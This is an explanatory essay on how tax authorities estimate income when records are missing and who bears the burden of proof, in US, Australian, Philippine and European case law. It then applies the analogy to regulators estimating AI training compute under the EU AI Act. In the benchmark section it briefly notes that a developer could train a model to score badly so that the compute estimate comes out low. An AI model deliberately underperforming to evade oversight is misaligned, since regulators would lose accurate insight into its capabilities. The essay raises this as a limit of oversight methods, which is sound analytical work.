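Suppose the British café owner who declared sales of £180,000 tells the officer that the month when her till recorded £20,000 was August. She gives him the dairy's invoices for ten months, which show that she bought 8.7 times as much milk over that period as in August alone. The invoices for two quieter months are missing, and she refuses to ask the dairy for copies. Judging by the months on either side, the officer thinks that in each missing month she bought between 60 and 90 per cent as much milk as in August.

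One officer assumes that sales rose and fell with milk purchases. This gives him total sales of 9.9 to 10.5 times August's, or £198,000 to £210,000. He chooses £210,000 because she is withholding the missing invoices. On this estimate, she has £30,000 of undeclared sales and owes £5,000 in VAT.

Another officer puts the invoices in the file without using them. He multiplies August's takings by 12 to get £240,000, then adds 25 per cent because she lost her till rolls. His estimate is £300,000, and the bill is £20,000.

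| Reviewer's question | Bill for £5,000 | Bill for £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Does evidence about the café support each step? | Yes, the till readings and milk invoices | No, nothing supports the extra 25% |
| Did the officer consider what the owner gave him? | Yes, and he adjusted for the season | No, he ignored the invoices |
| Does the method suit the business? | Yes, if milk is a fair guide to sales | No, he treated every month as August |
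| Can he explain his choice within the range? | Yes, the owner is withholding the missing invoices | No, he never worked out a range |
| Could the café really have sold this much? | Yes, on the evidence so far | He has no reason to think so |

The £5,000 bill may still be wrong, perhaps because customers drink more tea in winter or because the café sells ice cream in August that uses none of the dairy's milk. The owner can raise those points when she disputes the amount. The £20,000 bill has a more basic fault, because the officer ignored her evidence and charged her extra for losing her records.

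The result would probably be different if the second officer had never received the invoices, had honestly taken August for a typical month, and had left out the 25 per cent. He would have billed her for £10,000. That would probably be too much, but the tribunal could correct his mistake by reducing the bill.

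## Who has to prove what once the estimate is made

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties that matter when a café owner disputes an estimate. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring forward some evidence on a point. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the tribunal, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Take the American café owner who declared a profit of $70,000, which an examiner raised to $120,000 after adding up her bank deposits. Suppose she testifies that a $15,000 deposit was her brother repaying a loan. Her testimony is evidence, so she has met the burden of production. If the judge thinks the money is just as likely to have been takings, she hasn't met the burden of persuasion, and her income stays at $120,000. With a signed loan note and her brother's bank statement, she could probably get it down to $105,000. If the IRS bore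 the burden of persuasion, the judge would leave out the $15,000 even without those papers, because evenly balanced evidence wouldn't meet that burden.

### From the tax bill to the verdict

Foster Garvey's *Failure to Retain Adequate Business Records Will Lead to Disastrous Results* (2014), a law firm's note, describes an ordinary dispute between the IRS and Ydney Jay Hall, a lawyer who had no books for his practice. The IRS summoned his bank records and claimed that he had left $76,681 out of his 2008 return. In the federal circuit where he lived, the IRS needed only minimal evidence of unreported income, and the bank deposits were enough. Hall then had to prove that the figure was more likely wrong than right. By the time of the decision, the IRS had lowered its claim to $61,014. Hall offered only his own testimony, which the court called "self-serving and uncorroborated", and he lost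 on the full $61,014.

American courts usually trace the presumption of correctness to *Welch v. Helvering* (1933), a case about a deduction, not missing books. Welch had paid a bankrupt company's debts to restore his standing with its customers, and he wanted to deduct the payments. The Supreme Court said in one sentence that the tax commissioner's ruling had "the support of a presumption of correctness" and that Welch had to prove it wrong. Later judges applied that sentence to estimates. In *Mathias Schira and Susie Schira v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1957), a shipping clerk had stolen truckloads of buckets and cans from his employer, and nobody had recorded how many he took or what he earned from them. The commissioner estimated Schira's income from other evidence, including his confessions, and the court left it to Schira to disprove the result.

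The sentence in *Welch* doesn't specify how convincing the taxpayer's evidence must be. Some judges thought he only had to produce evidence against the assessment, and the government then had to persuade the court. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that view in *United States v. Lease* (1965). The government had sued Joseph Lease for $120,000 in tax, penalties and interest, mostly because of income he had earned in 1943 and 1944. The trial judge told the jury that Lease had to disprove the government's calculation on the balance of the evidence. Once he had shown that an item was wrong, however, the presumption disappeared for that item, and the government had to prove what he owed on it. The jury reduced the bill to $32,462.

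The appeals court approved these instructions. It took Lease's success after twenty years as a sign that the burden was not impossible to meet.

The IRS can also take on a burden of proof during a case. Under the U.S. Tax Court's *Rule 142. Burden of Proof*, the taxpayer normally bears the burden, but the IRS bears it for any increase it claims in its answer to the taxpayer's petition. If the IRS billed the café owner on an income of $120,000 and then argued for $150,000, it would have to prove the extra $30,000.

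### When the estimate is wrong and nobody knows the right figure

An earlier decision, *Helvering v. Taylor* (1935), meant that Lease did not have to prove the correct amount. Taylor had bought four utility companies for $96,030 and exchanged them for preferred and common shares in a new holding company. The preferred shares had first claim on the company's assets up to a fixed amount. The next year he gave up the preferred shares for $99,000. To calculate his gain, the commissioner had to decide how much of the $96,030 to count as the cost of those shares.

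Taylor attributed the whole cost to the preferred shares and reported a gain of $2,970. The commissioner relied on the holding company's later sale of the utilities for $194,930. Taylor's $99,000 was about 51 per cent of that price, so the commissioner attributed 51 per cent of the original cost to the preferred shares, which left a gain of $50,229. But Taylor's evidence showed that the utilities had risen in value only after he received the shares. When he acquired the preferred shares, they had first claim, up to $100,000, on assets that had cost only $96,030, so the common shares may have been worth little or nothing.

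Taylor had shown that the commissioner's division was unfair, but had not proved what a fair one would be. The commissioner argued that the bill should therefore stand. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because it would be unreasonable to make someone pay "a tax that confessedly he does not owe" just because he couldn't establish the right amount. Taylor could still owe some tax. The Court said that the Board of Tax Appeals, the forerunner of the Tax Court, should have rejected the commissioner's figure and then, if asked, heard evidence about a fair division. Justice Stone dissented because he thought the Board had no authority to change the bill when Taylor had not established any amount by which to reduce it.

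The same court noted that a taxpayer does have to prove how much the government owes him if he pays first and sues for a refund, and the size of any deduction he claims.

Australian law is much closer to Stone's position. In *Trautwein*, the hotel owner's case, Chief Justice Latham said that a taxpayer should normally have to show what correction would make the assessment right, or at least more nearly right. He allowed that the High Court of Australia might send the assessment back if the commissioner had no intelligible basis for the figure, even as an approximation. Latham did not have to settle the matter, because Trautwein had not shown an error that harmed him in any particular year. The equal division among seven years had probably made some of the figures too low.

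The High Court settled the matter in *Dalco* (1990). According to an Australian barrister's note, *Practical Tips on Satisfying the Burden of Proof* (Schulte, 2023), Dalco proved that the commissioner had taxed him on income that belonged to other entities, but he did not prove what his own income had been, and he lost. Justice Brennan explained, in a passage quoted by the Federal Court of Australia in *Commissioner of Taxation v Cheung* (2026), that a court that doesn't know all the important facts can't tell from one mistake whether the total is too high.

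The rule applies even to mistakes that the commissioner admits. In *Bosanac v Commissioner of Taxation* (2019), a High Court of Australia case, the commissioner had assessed Vlado Bosanac on $1,480,107 of income for 2009, but later conceded that two deposits, totalling $600,000, were not income. Bosanac asked the court to subtract the $600,000 from his assessed income. Justice Nettle refused because Bosanac had not proved his true income and might have had other income that the commissioner had never found.

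If the café were in Australia, with the same figures in Australian dollars, its owner could prove beyond doubt that her brother had repaid the $15,000 and still be taxed on $120,000. To bring that down to $105,000, she would also have to show that she had no unrecorded takings. In the United States, a court would probably tax her on $105,000 unless the IRS proved that she had earned more.

The logic of the Australian rule is sound. Removing a wrong item leaves the right total only if the examiner has found everything else, and without books he often hasn't. But the rule can leave someone with a bill that includes tax on money both sides know was never income. That is easier to defend when other evidence points to hidden earnings than when the tax office has searched every account and found nothing more. The American rule instead makes the government bear the risk that it has missed something.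 Taxpayers still have only a limited incentive to lose records, because they must prove that the original figure is wrong and a court can replace it.

The two countries may also differ less on facts like Taylor's. Brennan accepted that a taxpayer can win by correcting a single error if all the material facts are known and only their legal effect is in dispute. Nobody suspected Taylor of hiding income, and everyone knew what he had paid. But how to divide that cost fairly was still a question of fact, so an Australian court might not have applied the exception to him.

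Australian taxpayers keep challenging the rule. Sladen Legal's *FCT v Ross Part 3* reports that Justice Logan held in *Le* (2021) that a taxpayer could succeed by pointing out errors that had inflated a calculation based on growth in his assets. In *Ross*, another judge of the same court thought this would directly conflict with *Trautwein* and *Dalco*. The question came up again in the case of a Mr Wang, who had owned hotels in China and whom the tax office had assessed for $6.3 million plus $5.2 million in penalties. According to Accountants Daily's *Hotelier's $11m tax fight fails as court confirms all or nothing stance*, a tribunal held that he had to prove his income or lose the appeal, and the Federal Court upheld that approach in 2024. The commissioner can choose to be more generous, as in *Cheung*, where he agreed to reduce the assessed income by about $1.16 million.

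The Philippines also expects a taxpayer to prove the right figure. In *Sy Po vs. Court of Tax Appeals* (1988), the owner of a wine factory in Cebu refused to produce his books. Investigators seized 1,555 cases of alcohol and took statements from two former employees, and the tax bureau used this evidence to assess more than ₱12 million for several years. The owner had died by the time of the appeal, so his widow had to disprove the assessment. The Supreme Court presumed the assessment correct and upheld it because she had not brought enough evidence against it. The court relied on an earlier decision that required a taxpayer to prove his correct liability by fully disclosing the information he had.

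### When good records move the burden to the government

In 1998, Congress added section 7491, *Burden of proof*, to the US Internal Revenue Code. In disputes over income, estate and gift taxes, it shifts the burden of proving a fact from the taxpayer to the government if the taxpayer introduces credible evidence on that fact.

The conditions exclude most people whose records are missing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3*, the taxpayer must have kept all the records the law requires, be able to support the items she claims, and cooperate with reasonable IRS requests for information and interviews. Her evidence doesn't count as credible if the court finds it unworthy of belief. Companies, trusts and partnerships worth more than $7 million can't use the provision.

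The café owner therefore can't shift the burden by testifying about her brother's loan if she never kept sales records. If her records burned in a fire, she could argue that she had kept them until then, but she would still need other evidence to support the figures on her return. Mondaq's *Burden of Proof Shifted to IRS on Some Issues* predicted that the provision would help mainly in disputes such as those over the value of property or whether a salary was reasonable, where a taxpayer with perfect books may still disagree with the IRS. The article also suggested that IRS officials might settle more generously before trial if they feared bearing the burden in court.

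Section 7491(b) puts the burden of proof on the IRS when it relies solely on statistics about unrelated taxpayers, even if the taxpayer meets none of the conditions about records. Suppose the IRS taxed the café owner on $120,000 because that was the average profit of cafés in her state. Even if the average were accurate, it would contain no information about her café. If she had the burden of proof, she would have to show that she earned less than average. It makes sense to put the burden on the IRS instead, because it could have looked for evidence about her, such as her deposits or purchases, and didn't.

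The word "solely" narrows the rule considerably. If an examiner applied an industry markup to the café's own purchases, the IRS could argue that it had used evidence about this café as well as statistics. The rule also protects only individuals, so it wouldn't help the owner if a company ran the café.

### Estimating expenses without receipts

An owner without books may also be unable to prove what she spent. In the leading American case, the Broadway performer and producer George M. Cohan had spent large sums on travel and entertaining without keeping accounts. The Board of Tax Appeals allowed him no deduction because he couldn't prove the amounts. In *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930), the Second Circuit sent the case back, holding that Cohan had clearly spent something and the Board should have estimated the amount as closely as it could. The Board could make the estimate very unfavorable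 to him, since the uncertainty was his own fault.

Suppose the café owner paid cash for vegetables at a farmers' market every week. She says she spent $9,000 over the year, but has receipts only for March and April, which average $500 a month. A court could accept that she bought vegetables all year and allow a $6,000 deduction. It might allow only $5,000 if it suspected that spring prices were unusually high. A British officer who chooses the highest plausible income for a trader who is withholding evidence also resolves the uncertainty against the taxpayer.

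The court still needs a reasonable basis for its estimate. Hall, the lawyer without books, claimed $63,542 in travel and other business expenses but produced no receipts, bills or cheques, so the Tax Court allowed none of it. Lease claimed losses from what he called horse breeding and the government called gambling. His evidence was a few random bills, his own word and what he described as "a jumbled mess of figures". The trial judge told the jury not to reject an expense merely because Lease couldn't prove its exact amount. The jury still allowed him nothing for the losses, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict.

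Congress has since excluded some expenses from the *Cohan* rule. As Foster Garvey explains, section 274(d) of the tax code allows no deduction for travel, entertainment or gifts unless the taxpayer has adequate records or other evidence that supports his own account of the amount, date and business purpose. Most of Cohan's expenses were of this kind, so he would probably lose today.

### When officials destroyed the records

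Charles Heyman and George Golden argued that because state officers had destroyed their papers, they should not have to disprove their tax bills. Both men took illegal bets and had paid part of a federal tax on them. State officers investigating lotteries had seized their betting slips and summaries and shown them to an IRS agent, who worked out each man's average daily business and projected it over the whole period. A state court later ordered the officers to return the papers, but they had already destroyed them.

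The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Charles Heyman v. United States of America* (1974) rejected the argument. The seized papers covered only a short time, so they could not have shown how much the men took in on other days even if they had survived. Tax regulations required daily records of every bet, which would have been the best evidence against the projection, but neither man had kept them. The court therefore held that they could not complain about losing the few papers they had.

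Golden also claimed that some of the slips recorded bets he had passed on to other bookmakers. If so, the agent's daily average was too high. He offered only his own word, and the court said that wasn't enough. His complaint about the missing papers seems stronger on this point than on the projection, because the slips might have supported his claim.

The judges did not decide what would happen to a taxpayer who had kept every required record and lost them through an official's fault. They said only that if the argument "could ever have validity", it had none here. In the Philippine case of the cinema owner whose books the tax bureau had lost, the court left the burden of proof on him but gave him another hearing. That compromise is reasonable when the tax authority itself is to blame. The right approach is less obvious when another part of government destroyed the papers, as in Golden's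 case, where the court noted that nobody accused the federal government of any fault.

### Proving a negative

The most serious objection to putting the burden of proof on the taxpayer is that she may have to prove that something never happened. If the IRS says the café owner received another $50,000 in cash, no document will show that she didn't. Good books would at least show what she did receive, but in this case she has none.

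The usual reply is that she can get evidence from other people, such as her bank, her suppliers and her staff. She can even prove a negative by accounting for everything else. Schulte suggests that an Australian taxpayer first prove her income and deductions, then explain each receipt that the commissioner wrongly counted, and then show that her assets grew no faster than her known income would allow. This is the net-worth method used in her defence. If her spending and savings match her known income, she is unlikely to have earned another $50,000.

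The reply is least convincing when cash is involved. Someone who spends undeclared takings on meals and holidays may have no more wealth at the end of the year than someone who never had the takings, so stable wealth alone proves little. The painter Portillo faced a similar difficulty with the cash that a contractor claimed to have paid him. A full survey of the taxpayer's assets is also demanding and expensive, according to Schulte, and should ideally be done by an expert. A café owner assessed for an extra $5,000 may find it cheaper to pay, even if she would win a challenge.

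Banks and suppliers may have discarded their copies of a taxpayer's records by the time she needs them, and some honest arrangements never produce any papers. In *Cheung*, the tax office treated nearly $33 million of deposits over 11 years as income. Mr Cheung said they were gifts from his elder sister, who owned a business in Vanuatu, and that she gave them because of family tradition. The trial judge heard the sister give evidence and believed her completely. The Federal Court of Australia nevertheless allowed the commissioner's appeal in May 2026, because the evidence as a whole did not establish Cheung's account. According to Lawyers Weekly's *When should an appellate court disbelieve witnesses it never saw*, the documents overwhelmingly contradicted the witnesses. That is a good reason to doubt his account, but the decision also means that a family with few documents can't rely on a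 judge finding its witnesses honest.

*Liang Case* (Lau, 2025) describes a smaller dispute of the same kind. A trust run by a family of restaurant owners had received seven unexplained deposits, totalling $735,825, which the family said were loans or investments from their parents. The family won before a single judge, Justice Logan, but lost on appeal. Justice Logan had opened his judgment with a paper by Robin Woellner and Julie Zelter that compares the taxpayer's burden to Sisyphus's endless task of pushing a boulder uphill.

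Some American courts have responded by lightening the burden. In *United States of America v. John Besase* (1980), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, the government claimed that seven men had secretly run a single illegal lottery in Toledo, Ohio, with income of about $145,000 a month. The men had registered three small partnerships, which together reported between $5,000 and $10,000 a month. The court held that if the men reasonably denied the secret partnership and offered some evidence, the government had to prove that it existed. It is hard to prove that a partnership does not exist, and a gambler who opened his accounts to show that he owed less federal tax might give Ohio the evidence to prosecute him.

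The government then failed to prove its case against four of the men. It succeeded against the other three, whom witnesses and papers linked to a hidden counting room. Agents had raided the room and found adding-machine tapes for four betting days, which averaged $6,625.42. The government projected that average over nearly three years. The three men had a lighter burden in denying any part in the business, but because they denied it, they offered no evidence about its size. Once they lost on that point, the court accepted the projection, which nobody had challenged.

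This seems a sensible way to treat a taxpayer who really is being asked to prove a negative. She has to offer a believable denial and whatever evidence she can reasonably get, and the authority then has to connect her with the income. The rule is less helpful to an owner who admits running the café and disputes only its takings, because she can usually find some evidence of how much it sold.

### Penalties and fraud

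A taxpayer doesn't admit fraud by failing to disprove an estimate. If the tax on the café owner's $50,000 of undeclared income is $12,500 and she offers no evidence, she owes the $12,500. The 75 per cent fraud penalty would add $9,375, but only if the IRS proved that she meant to evade tax. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit required clear and convincing evidence of fraud, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. Lease disproved much of his assessment on the balance of probabilities, but the jury still found fraud. The court pointed to his failure to keep records and his habit of putting property in other people's names. In Toledo, the Sixth Circuit asked only whether fraud was more likely than not, and relied on the hidden room and years of unreported bets.

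Missing records can make a lesser penalty easy to impose. Hall also had to pay a 20 per cent penalty for negligence, because American law treats failure to keep adequate records as negligence. Section 7491(c) requires the IRS to produce some evidence before an individual has to answer a penalty, but the lack of records may be enough. Hall could have avoided the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, but he offered no evidence of either. An owner whose books burned in an accident would have a much stronger defence.

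In Australia, the taxpayer may have to disprove the misconduct as well. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Laureti v Commissioner of Taxation* (2026), the commissioner had charged a penalty for intentional disregard of tax law, and Laureti had to prove that he had not intentionally disregarded it. But the commissioner had not said clearly which law he meant, and Justice Perry held that the case was unsuitable for summary judgment, which would have decided it without a full trial. Bruce reports in *The Burden of Proof* that a parliamentary committee recommended in 2021 that the commissioner should have to prove fraud or evasion when relying on it to reopen old assessments. It had made the same recommendation in 2015.

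European human rights law lets a state presume that a taxpayer is liable for a penalty, within limits. In *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002), the Swedish tax authority had estimated a Stockholm taxi operator's income and added surcharges, which under Swedish law were normally 20 or 40 per cent of the unpaid tax. It did not have to prove that he had been dishonest or careless. The European Court of Human Rights treated the surcharges as criminal in nature, so the presumption of innocence applied. It held that a state may still presume liability if it keeps the presumption within reasonable limits, considers how much is at stake, and leaves the taxpayer a real chance to defend himself. Sweden had met this standard because a taxpayer could have the surcharge cancelled if he had a good excuse for the error. But the court also found that the authority had denied the taxi operator effective access to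 a court by taking so long to reconsider its decisions while it was already collecting the money.

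## Estimating training compute without usable accelerator logs

A regulator has to calculate a compute figure before it can ask a developer to disprove it. Without usable accelerator logs, the regulator has to start from other records, as a tax officer starts from the milk supplier's invoices when a café's till rolls are missing. The developer must have bought or rented chips and used electricity, and it probably kept copies of the model.

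Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to turn such records into a total. They wrote as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published the study in October 2025. One is the basic sum for accelerators:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The other counts the arithmetic that training the model required:

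training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A *parameter* is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a *token* is a word or part of a word. To process a token, the chips multiply by each parameter once and add the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

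The table lists the evidence that a regulator might still find, and the tax method that each kind most resembles.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who holds it | Main source of error | Closest tax method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and cloud bills | Chip-hours available | Chip sellers, cloud companies, the developer | The chips may have sat idle or done other work | Markup on goods bought |
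| Electricity | How long the equipment ran | The electricity supplier, the data centre | Assumed power per chip, idle draw and cooling | Sales inferred from flour or milk |
| Model size and training data | Operations the training required | Mostly the developer | Wrong count of tokens, or of passes through the data | Units times price |
| Saved checkpoints | Progress between two dates | The developer, its storage company | Missing copies and abandoned runs | The till's running grand total |
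| Benchmark scores | How capable the model is | Anyone who can use the model | Better methods reach the same score with less compute | Ratios for the sector |

### Chip purchases and cloud bills

An invoice shows that a developer bought chips, but not which model it trained on them. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, but according to Erben and colleagues it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of them. An investigator who assumed that Meta had used the whole purchase on this model would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 21.

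A cloud bill is more useful because it gives the hours as well as the number of chips. Cloud companies also keep technical data for billing and monitoring performance. If a customer used tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks, it was probably training a large model.

The size of the run is harder to establish. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator estimate it by multiplying the rented chips' peak speed by the hours available and an assumed utilisation, or from data on traffic between the chips. They warn that both methods give only an upper bound on one customer's training run, because the customer may have used some of the hours for other work. But the first gives an upper bound only if the assumed utilisation is at least as high as the real one.

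The bound also covers only one cloud company, so a developer that split its training between two could exceed a threshold without either seeing a large enough run. If the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, the bill is not very independent evidence. European regulators have a further difficulty because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes from an American order, since revoked, that cloud companies can report such information, but that nobody has tested the reports against customers who are trying to evade them.

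Suppose a cloud bill shows that a developer rented 4,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put an H100's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP per second. The developer's training compute then depends on the utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
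| 40% | 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 50% | 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 60% | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 100% | 2.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP falls within this range. In one example, the Commission takes a model trained for 370,000 H100 hours, assumes 50 per cent utilisation, and calculates 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The same assumption would put the invented developer just over the threshold. But the Commission chose 50 per cent to illustrate the formula, so the figure is not evidence of how efficiently this developer used its chips.

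### How high utilisation really is

Erben and colleagues give a utilisation range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models, citing work published in 2022. Some recent runs fall at the bottom of that range or below it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for steady running in the main phase of training, and 18 per cent once the slow periods after restarts are included. In later phases, when the developers trained the model on much longer texts, utilisation fell to 13.7 per cent and then to 7.7 per cent.

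*EngGPT2* (2026) reports similar figures for another language model. The chips averaged about 21 per cent in the main phase and 31 per cent in its best segments, but only 8 per cent in a later phase and less than 10 per cent in the final one. The developers applied a separate rate to each phase and calculated a total of 5.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Using 21 per cent throughout would have overestimated the compute for the later phases by a factor of two or more.

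These figures don't justify assuming 20 per cent for every developer. EngGPT2 used less than a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold, and a company spending far more on a run has more reason to tune it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, advises developers to aim for more than 40 per cent. It also explains that they may miss that target because chips have to exchange results and wait for one another. On a cluster of 512 chips, scattering a job at random across the network can make it two to three times slower.

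A regulator that knows how the network connected the chips can therefore narrow the range. It could also ask the developer to run the same training program on the same machines for a few hours and measure the speed. This resembles watching a café's till for a week and has a similar weakness, because a developer that knows it is being watched could run the program slowly on purpose.

The peak speed is uncertain because a chip calculates faster when it uses less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak, according to Erben and colleagues. The figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. If the invented developer used 8-bit numbers, the peak would be about twice as high, and 40 per cent of that would give 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead of 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

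The utilisation rate and the peak must also refer to the same number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training with 4-bit numbers against the chip's 16-bit peak, and points out that utilisation on this basis can exceed 100 per cent. An investigator who took a rate measured against the 16-bit peak and multiplied it by the 8-bit peak would double the estimate by mistake.

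Another difficulty is that chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The usual published measure, model FLOP utilisation, leaves out this recomputation, but counters inside the chips include it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 chips in which the developers' software reported 26 per cent utilisation while the counters showed 34 per cent. Including recomputation raised the software's figure to 33 per cent.

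The gap between the compute a developer declares and the compute its chips perform could matter a great deal near a threshold. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Both figures are correct because the declared one excludes recomputation. The Commission's guidelines also exclude it, so a regulator applying them would have to deduct recomputation from any estimate based on counters in the chips.

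### Electricity

A half-hourly electricity meter can show when the chips were working and when they were idle. If the data show that the 4,000 chips were active 80 per cent of the time, the highest estimate falls from 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the threshold.

This reduction is correct only if the 60 per cent utilisation applies to the hours when the chips were active. Some published rates, such as Beam's 18 per cent, already include slow periods after interruptions, so an investigator who reduced them again could count some of the lost time twice. The highest estimate is also just below 10<sup>25</sup>, and would reach it if the chips were active for 81.3 per cent of the time instead of 80.

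The regulator may have only the site's total electricity bill, say for 5,944 megawatt-hours over the 60 days. It must first subtract the electricity used for cooling and power distribution. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment used. With a PUE of 1.2, the equipment used about 4,953 megawatt-hours, an average of 860 watts for each chip and its share of the server.

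An idle chip still draws power, so the regulator also needs to know the draw in each state:

active share = (average draw − idle draw) ÷ (working draw − idle draw)

If a chip and its share of the server draw 1,000 watts when working and 300 watts when idle, the chips were active for 560 ÷ 700, or 80 per cent of the time. All the power figures are invented. The table shows how the result changes if one of them is wrong, with utilisation during active hours held at 60 per cent.

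| Assumption changed | Active share | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 80% | 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Working draw of 900 watts | 93% | 1.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Working draw of 1,200 watts | 62% | 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Idle draw of 500 watts | 72% | 8.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| No idle draw at all | 86% | 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| PUE of 1.1 | 91% | 1.12 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
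| PUE of 1.58 | 50% | 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

If the working draw were 989 watts instead of 1,000, an error of about 1 per cent, the highest estimate would reach the threshold. The table's PUE range is realistic. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) gives typical values of 1.1 to 1.6, and *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites an average of 1.58 for data centres in 2023. The regulator should therefore get the PUE for the specific site and period, or preferably a meter reading from the computing equipment alone.

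*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that many published estimates of AI energy use multiply the manufacturer's rated maximum power by the training time. It instead uses measurements from real machines. If chips draw less than the rated maximum, using that maximum makes an energy estimate too high, but it makes a compute estimate based on an electricity bill too low, because the same amount of energy appears to cover fewer hours of work.

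Electricity use is better evidence of when the chips ran than of how many calculations they performed, because chips also draw power while they wait for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that they can then appear busy while their useful output falls, so power is a fair guide to utilisation only when arithmetic speed limits the job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers multiplying a chip's power use by the number of operations it performs per watt, but notes that this ratio is hard to determine. The ratio changes with temperature, wear and other conditions, and some of the power goes to memory, communication and leakage.

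### Model size and training data

If the regulator knows how large the model is and how much text the developer trained it on, it doesn't need the chip-hours. Suppose the invented model has 70 billion parameters, all active, and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The second formula gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This would mean that the 4,000 chips averaged 31 per cent of their peak over the 60 days, or 38 per cent while active. Both rates are plausible, so the two sets of evidence are consistent.

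The formula is fairly accurate when its inputs are right. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare its result of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a passage, which increases with the length of the text. Only about 5 per cent of Llama's training used very long texts, and the formula would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on them.

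Wrong inputs can cause much larger errors. If a model has 700 billion parameters but uses only 70 billion for each token, an investigator who counts them all will overestimate its compute tenfold. The number of tokens is even easier to get wrong, because developers sometimes train on the same text repeatedly. One model in the Commission's guidelines had 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but its developer made 164 passes through the dataset. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, and its training compute was 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. An investigator who found the dataset and assumed a single pass would get less than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

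The formula also misses some of the work in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model generates answers and learns from how well they score. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, even if the developer throws the answer away. The chip-hours include this work, so heavy reinforcement learning is one possible explanation if the estimate based on chips is much higher than the one based on tokens.

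The developer holds most of this information and may regard the model's design and the dataset's size as trade secrets. Anyone can count the parameters of an openly released model, but its files don't show how many tokens it processed in training. The regulator would have to look for the token count in technical reports, dataset files, or correspondence with the data's suppliers.

### Saved checkpoints

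A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training so that the run can resume after a failure. It often includes the number of training steps completed so far, which is a cumulative count like a till's running grand total.

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model processed 15 million tokens in each step. Only two checkpoints survive, one from day 24 marked step 400,000 and one from day 36 marked step 600,000. Between them, the model processed 3 trillion tokens, which took 1.26 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At peak speed, the 4,000 chips could have performed 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in those 12 days, so their average utilisation was 31 per cent.

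This is much better evidence of utilisation than a range from other companies' models, because it comes from the run itself. If the run lasted 60 days and nothing changed, the regulator can apply the 12-day rate to the whole run and again get 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. But the 12 days may not be typical. *EngGPT2* shows how much utilisation can fall in later phases, and the developer may also have changed the number of tokens per step or reduced the number of chips.

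Checkpoints come from the developer's own storage, so the regulator should compare their dates with records that someone else keeps, such as a storage company's backups. Checkpoints also show only the versions that the developer kept, so they won't reveal a run that it abandoned after three weeks and deleted.

### Benchmark performance

If no other evidence survives, the regulator can test the model. Models trained with more compute generally predict unseen text better and score higher on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from a model's scores to the compute it probably needed. The regulator needs only access to the model, not the developer's confidential information.

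The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the comparison models match the one being assessed. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given score, a regulator that compares a model trained that way with older ones will estimate twice the true amount. Training a small model on a larger one's answers, or letting a model use more compute on each question after training, can also raise its scores without a matching increase in its own training compute. A developer that wants a low estimate could train its model to do badly on the test.

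The German table of sector ratios has the same weakness. Erben and colleagues recommend using benchmark scores to spot models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, then investigating those models further. The Australian Taxation Office uses its small-business benchmarks in a similar way, and this use is more realistic than calculating a total.

### How closely the two formulas agree

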